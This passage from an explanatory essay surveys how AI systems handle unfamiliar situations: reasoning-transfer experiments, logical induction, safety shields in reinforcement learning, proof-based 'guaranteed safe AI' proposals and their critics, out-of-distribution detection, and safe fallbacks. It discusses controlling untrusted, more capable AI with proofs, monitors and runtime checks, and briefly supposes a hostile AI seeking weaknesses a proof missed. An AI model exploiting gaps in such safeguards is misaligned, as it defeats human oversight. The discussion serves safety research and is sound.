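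Training on one type of reasoning helped most with that type. Llama-3.1-8B gained up to 56 percentage points on deduction, 46 on induction and 42 on abduction. Transfer to other types was much less reliable. Across 16 combinations of student, teacher and training method, training on deduction raised induction scores in nine and abduction scores in nine. Training on abduction raised deduction scores in only four and induction scores in five. A weak teacher could also do harm, as when Qwen3-8B trained on solutions written by a Llama model and mostly got worse at the puzzles.

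Cao and colleagues then tested the models on more realistic problems in ordinary language, such as detective stories and claims from Twitter. These are the best average scores for each kind of training:

| Training puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 58.7% | 70.1% |
| Induction | 57.6% | 69.5% |
| Abduction | 56.8% | 69.3% |
| All three | 56.1% | 69.0% |

Training on puzzles raised scores on realistic problems by up to 14.6 points, so some of the skill carried over from symbols to language. The type of puzzle made little difference, however. The three types also did not reinforce one another, since training on all three together gave slightly lower scores than training on any one alone.

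The labels "induction" and "deduction" may also be misleading. People and programs often solve the deduction puzzles by guessing a value, working out its consequences and backtracking if they find a contradiction. Training on those puzzles is therefore partly practice in guess and check, which could explain why it transferred best. Number sequences are a very narrow kind of induction, since the solver doesn't have to choose experiments or invent vocabulary.

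### Odds for statements not yet proved

A system that proves theorems has to decide which lemmas to attempt, so it needs to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Standard probability theory doesn't help much, because it requires anyone certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. By that standard, anyone certain of the usual axioms should have given the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 1 long before the proof of November 2026 showed that it follows from them. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet.

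Their design combines a slow theorem prover with an imaginary betting market. Each day the prover may add new theorems to its list, and the market sets a price for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are all the programs that can decide reasonably quickly what to buy and sell, based on the prices so far. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. We calculate a trader's profits and losses under every combination of true and false statements that the prover has not yet ruled out.

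For example, suppose the market charges 50 cents for a statement and 30 cents for its negation. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and one of them must pay $1. If the market kept mispricing statements this way, the trader could make unlimited money without risk. The two prices must therefore come to add up to $1.

The criterion also requires learning from experience. Suppose that every day the market prices the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, long before the prover can work it out. If the price is always 30 cents, a trader can sell one share in each claim. After 1,000 claims have been settled, about 100 of the digits will have been 7s, so the trader will have collected $300 and paid out about $100. To prevent such profits from growing forever, the market has to lower its price to about 10 cents, unless some quick method can predict the digits better. It does this by induction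 from the digits settled so far. Once the prover works out a digit by deduction, the price of that claim moves towards $1 if the digit is a 7 and towards zero otherwise.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion by simulating a growing collection of traders and finding prices at which they cannot profit much as a group. Unlike Solomonoff's full scheme, the algorithm can run on a computer, though far too slowly for practical use. The criterion also applies only in the long run. Traders can still make limited profits, and the limit may be large, so the market's price for a particular statement can be badly wrong when someone needs it.

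## Can guarantees or safe fallbacks replace adaptation?

A learner's estimates can be badly wrong when someone needs them. Designers can deal with this by limiting what a system does. They can prove in advance that it will never enter a forbidden state, or have it stop when it meets something unfamiliar. If these methods worked everywhere, machines would not need to infer new rules after deployment.

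### How a shield works

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks any that could lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. To save energy, an agent learns by trial and error when to open the inlet valve. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre flows out every second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

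Opening the valve can therefore add up to 3 × 2 = 6 litres before the agent can close it again. From 93 litres, the level reaches 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve can lower the level by up to 3 litres, so when the tank is nearly empty the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Between these limits, the shield doesn't restrict the agent.

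In harder problems, a program finds the limits by treating the task as a game against the environment. It marks the forbidden states, then keeps marking states from which the environment could force the system into a marked one, until none are left. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state. The game for the tank has 602 states. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it holds even for a neural network that nobody understands.

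### Where the shield's model comes from

The proof depends on the flow rates. Somebody measured the inlet and assumed it would never deliver more than 2 litres per second, which is induction. If the water pressure rises and the inlet delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The proof would still be valid, but one of its premises would be false. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that match its model. Once the shield detects a departure from the model, its rules permit every action.

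Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) discuss a mine pump in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

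Their remedy uses induction to repair the rules. When a monitor detects a broken assumption, it pauses the agent, and a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If the system can no longer guarantee everything, the program also weakens a guarantee, for example to "run the pump at high water unless there is methane". In tests on the mine pump and a video game, agents with this adaptive shield obeyed the rules perfectly and earned nearly the highest possible reward. But the repaired rules are easier to obey than the original ones. People also still have to decide which guarantee to weaken, because observing water and methane together does not show whether a flood or an explosion is worse.

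A shield can also learn probabilities from data. Suppose a robot has crossed a wet floor 100 times without slipping. The simplest estimate of its chance of slipping is zero, and a shield using that estimate would always let it cross. But we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 3%. If the acceptable limit is 1%, a shield that uses this upper bound needs about 300 crossings without a slip before it allows another, and those would have to come from a simulator or another safe setting.

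In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields that are cautious in this way by assuming the worst probabilities consistent with the data. They prove that such a shield keeps the risk below its limit with high confidence, without blocking any policy that would be safe under those probabilities. In their experiments, shields that relied on single estimates could exceed the limit. However, the data must come from the environment where the robot will work, so the earlier crossings no longer support the guarantee if someone polishes the floor.

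*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that updates the shield while the agent explores. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, even with heavy penalties for accidents, because frequent rewards outweighed the penalties. The first update, after 1,000 rounds of practice, changed the shield most. Until then, the agent's safety depended largely on the designer's initial assumptions, and a shield based on optimistic assumptions allowed almost everything.

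### The case for proof-based safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using proofs to control AI systems much more capable than people. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false theorem, and a simple program can check its proofs. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write software or direct a drone if it also proved that the result met their specification. Secure hardware would operate only when given a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing else can guarantee control, because a hostile AI would look for any weakness that a proof had not ruled out.

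*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a general design with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, in the model, the specification holds or its probability of failing is below some limit. One advantage is that regulators and the public can see and challenge the assumptions.

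The proposal openly relies on induction. Engineers can write the world model by hand for some aircraft controllers, but in more complex settings a program has to learn it from data. Many learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations, so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests inferring a probability distribution over many possible models, though it acknowledges that exact inference is usually infeasible.

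It also gives a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second. The guarantee is then 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day and only 7.5% for 30 days. These are lower bounds, so the system may do much better, but nobody has proved that it will. Someone also has to justify the value of ε. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million error-free steps, or 35 days of observation, in conditions like those the system will face.

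### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harm happens in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers proved that certain bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they did not prove that it would land. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

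Dickson considers biology much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences, but he argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022 the state of the art was simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The necessary measurements are also missing, since a scan of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to check that her machine was the one it described.

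Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Ammann proposes checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a human body.

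This is a good answer to the demand for exactness, but someone still has to know that the real world stays within the model's limits. In the virus example, the test is enough only if DNA cannot do harm in any other way, and Dickson mentions that it could be inserted directly into human cells. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro offers a simpler solution. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it cannot make anything else. That is far more practical, but the board would need biological knowledge, which comes from induction, and the machine would refuse every new sequence.

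Ammann also quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who thinks that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because it would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. One of her replies is to use two controllers. A capable but unproven controller runs the system as long as a simple backup could still bring it to safety. Before each action, a checker looks a step or two ahead and switches to the backup if recovery is about to become impossible. The proof then only has to cover a short period, which makes errors in the model much less likely to matter. But the checker has to recognise the last safe moment to switch, and the backup has to work in the unexpected situation that led to the switch.

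Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. A critic replied that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This seems unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, which is what the monitor checks. But the reply does show how much the word "guaranteed" can mislead. Yu (2026) adds in *Towards Safe World Models* that even a model that predicts accurately may not be safe to use, because errors in memory, planning or execution can also lead to dangerous decisions.

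### What has been built since

The best results so far are in software. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. One of the test systems was a helicopter with a crew. Software is a favourable case because its designers wrote the rules it follows. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the biological proposals wildly beyond the state of the art. He supports using AI to write verified software, but does not think this can replace other work on AI safety.

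The British research agency ARIA also set out to test the idea on physical systems, with a £59 million programme that originally aimed to show that AI could help run things like energy grids under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 it cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on a specialised machine-learning team and moved the money to general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the abilities needed anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, though the first projects, including one on medicine supply chains, will continue to their planned end.

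ARIA says it made the change mainly because of the speed of AI progress, and has not said that modelling physical systems proved too hard. The programme will still provide less evidence on Dickson's main objection. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modelling or specification. The machine-checked mathematics of 2026 supports the first part of his prediction but provides little evidence on the second. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment in a form that programs can also verify, but this is a research plan and not a working system.

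### Noticing the unfamiliar

A system that is supposed to stop in unfamiliar situations has to recognise them. It can check how confident its network is, how far an input lies from the training examples, or whether several separately trained networks disagree. It can also estimate how probable the input is under the training distribution.

The last method is less reliable than it looks, even though it sounds like the definition of out-of-distribution. Suppose the training data are sequences of 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, which nobody would expect to see. A detector that flags improbable sequences would rate it the most normal of all. A better detector would also flag sequences that are too probable. But 600 heads followed by 400 tails would still pass, because it is exactly as probable as an ordinary jumble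 of 600 heads and 400 tails. To catch it, the designer has to think to check for long runs.

This is a general problem. In research that began with a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in several settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar cases reliably. For example, a program might learn from photographs of edible mushrooms, a tenth of which are pale, using only their colour. In one forest, no unfamiliar species is pale, so the program should accept pale mushrooms. In another, half the mushrooms belong to an unfamiliar poisonous species that is always pale. Ten out of eleven pale mushrooms there are poisonous, so the program should reject them. The training photographs are the same for both forests, so any rule about pale mushrooms does badly in one of them, and more photographs of edible mushrooms would not help.

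The result depends on what the unfamiliar cases are allowed to look like. If they never look like familiar ones, the mushroom problem disappears. Fang and colleagues note that some of their theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also find that detection works reasonably well in practice, and they show that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard of learning. Roughly, the stricter standard requires a single number of examples that is enough for every problem, while the weaker one lets the number depend on the problem. This is encouraging for research but less useful to an engineer, who may not know which problem she has or, therefore, how many examples she needs.

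Even a good detector can raise too many false alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of familiar scenes will raise more than 100 false alarms for every unfamiliar scene it catches. A car that stopped for all of them would be unusable. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more unfamiliar scenes.

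Some changes do not show in the input, as with the patients in the rehabilitation centre or the motor with its wires reversed. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes can catch such changes, but only after at least one prediction has failed. That delay is acceptable if the first mistake is harmless.

### When stopping is safe

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a shield for language models that use software tools. One certificate can cover any model, because a file system responds to "delete" in the same way whoever gives the command. The proof explicitly assumes that there is a safe halted state in which the system can remain forever. That is often reasonable for software, but it is false for many machines:

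| System | Effect of stopping | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car | The trip starts late | Yes |
| Agent editing files | The files stay as they are | Usually, unless it stops halfway through a set of linked changes |
| Pump in a mine | The water rises | Only for a while |
| Car on a freeway | It blocks a lane | Only if it can first leave the traffic |
| Aircraft in flight | It cannot stop in the air | No, it has to keep flying until it lands |
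| City-wide robotaxi fleet | Streets jam and emergency vehicles cannot pass | Not if many cars stop together |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same point about a moving car, and therefore calls for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Reaching that state also depends on a model. A car at 65 miles per hour needs about 60 metres to stop on a dry road, but about 420 metres on ice if its deceleration falls from 7 to 1 metre per second squared. It also has to steer and track the traffic while it slows down. If the road surface is unfamiliar, the backup may fail for the same reason as the original plan.

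Designers also need to assess what happens when many machines use the same fallback at once. In the San Francisco blackout, waiting for advice was reasonable for a single robotaxi but harmful when many did it together.

### When a fallback is enough

A fallback removes a machine's need to infer new rules if it meets four conditions:

1. The machine starts the fallback in time, either because it notices the problem or because the fallback begins automatically, for instance when a signal stops arriving.
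2. The machine can still reach the safe state, even if the surprise has damaged its sensors or changed how it moves.
3. The result is acceptable in every situation the machine might plausibly be in, including when many other machines do the same thing.
4. The safe state lasts until someone else solves the problem, or the task can simply remain undone.

The first three conditions depend on knowledge of the world that the designers gained by induction. The fourth often leaves more induction to the people who take over. A fallback can therefore replace learning by the machine, but somebody usually still has to learn. For example, when MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response" for a new bacterium, a doctor still had to find out how to treat the patient.

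A safe fallback also makes the machine less useful each time it is used. A car that parks whenever it is unsure may be very safe, but it will leave many trips unfinished. Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways is a good fallback for closed lanes, because passengers can take other roads while engineers look for a fix. Doctors treating an unknown infection have no equivalent, since their patients may get worse while they wait.
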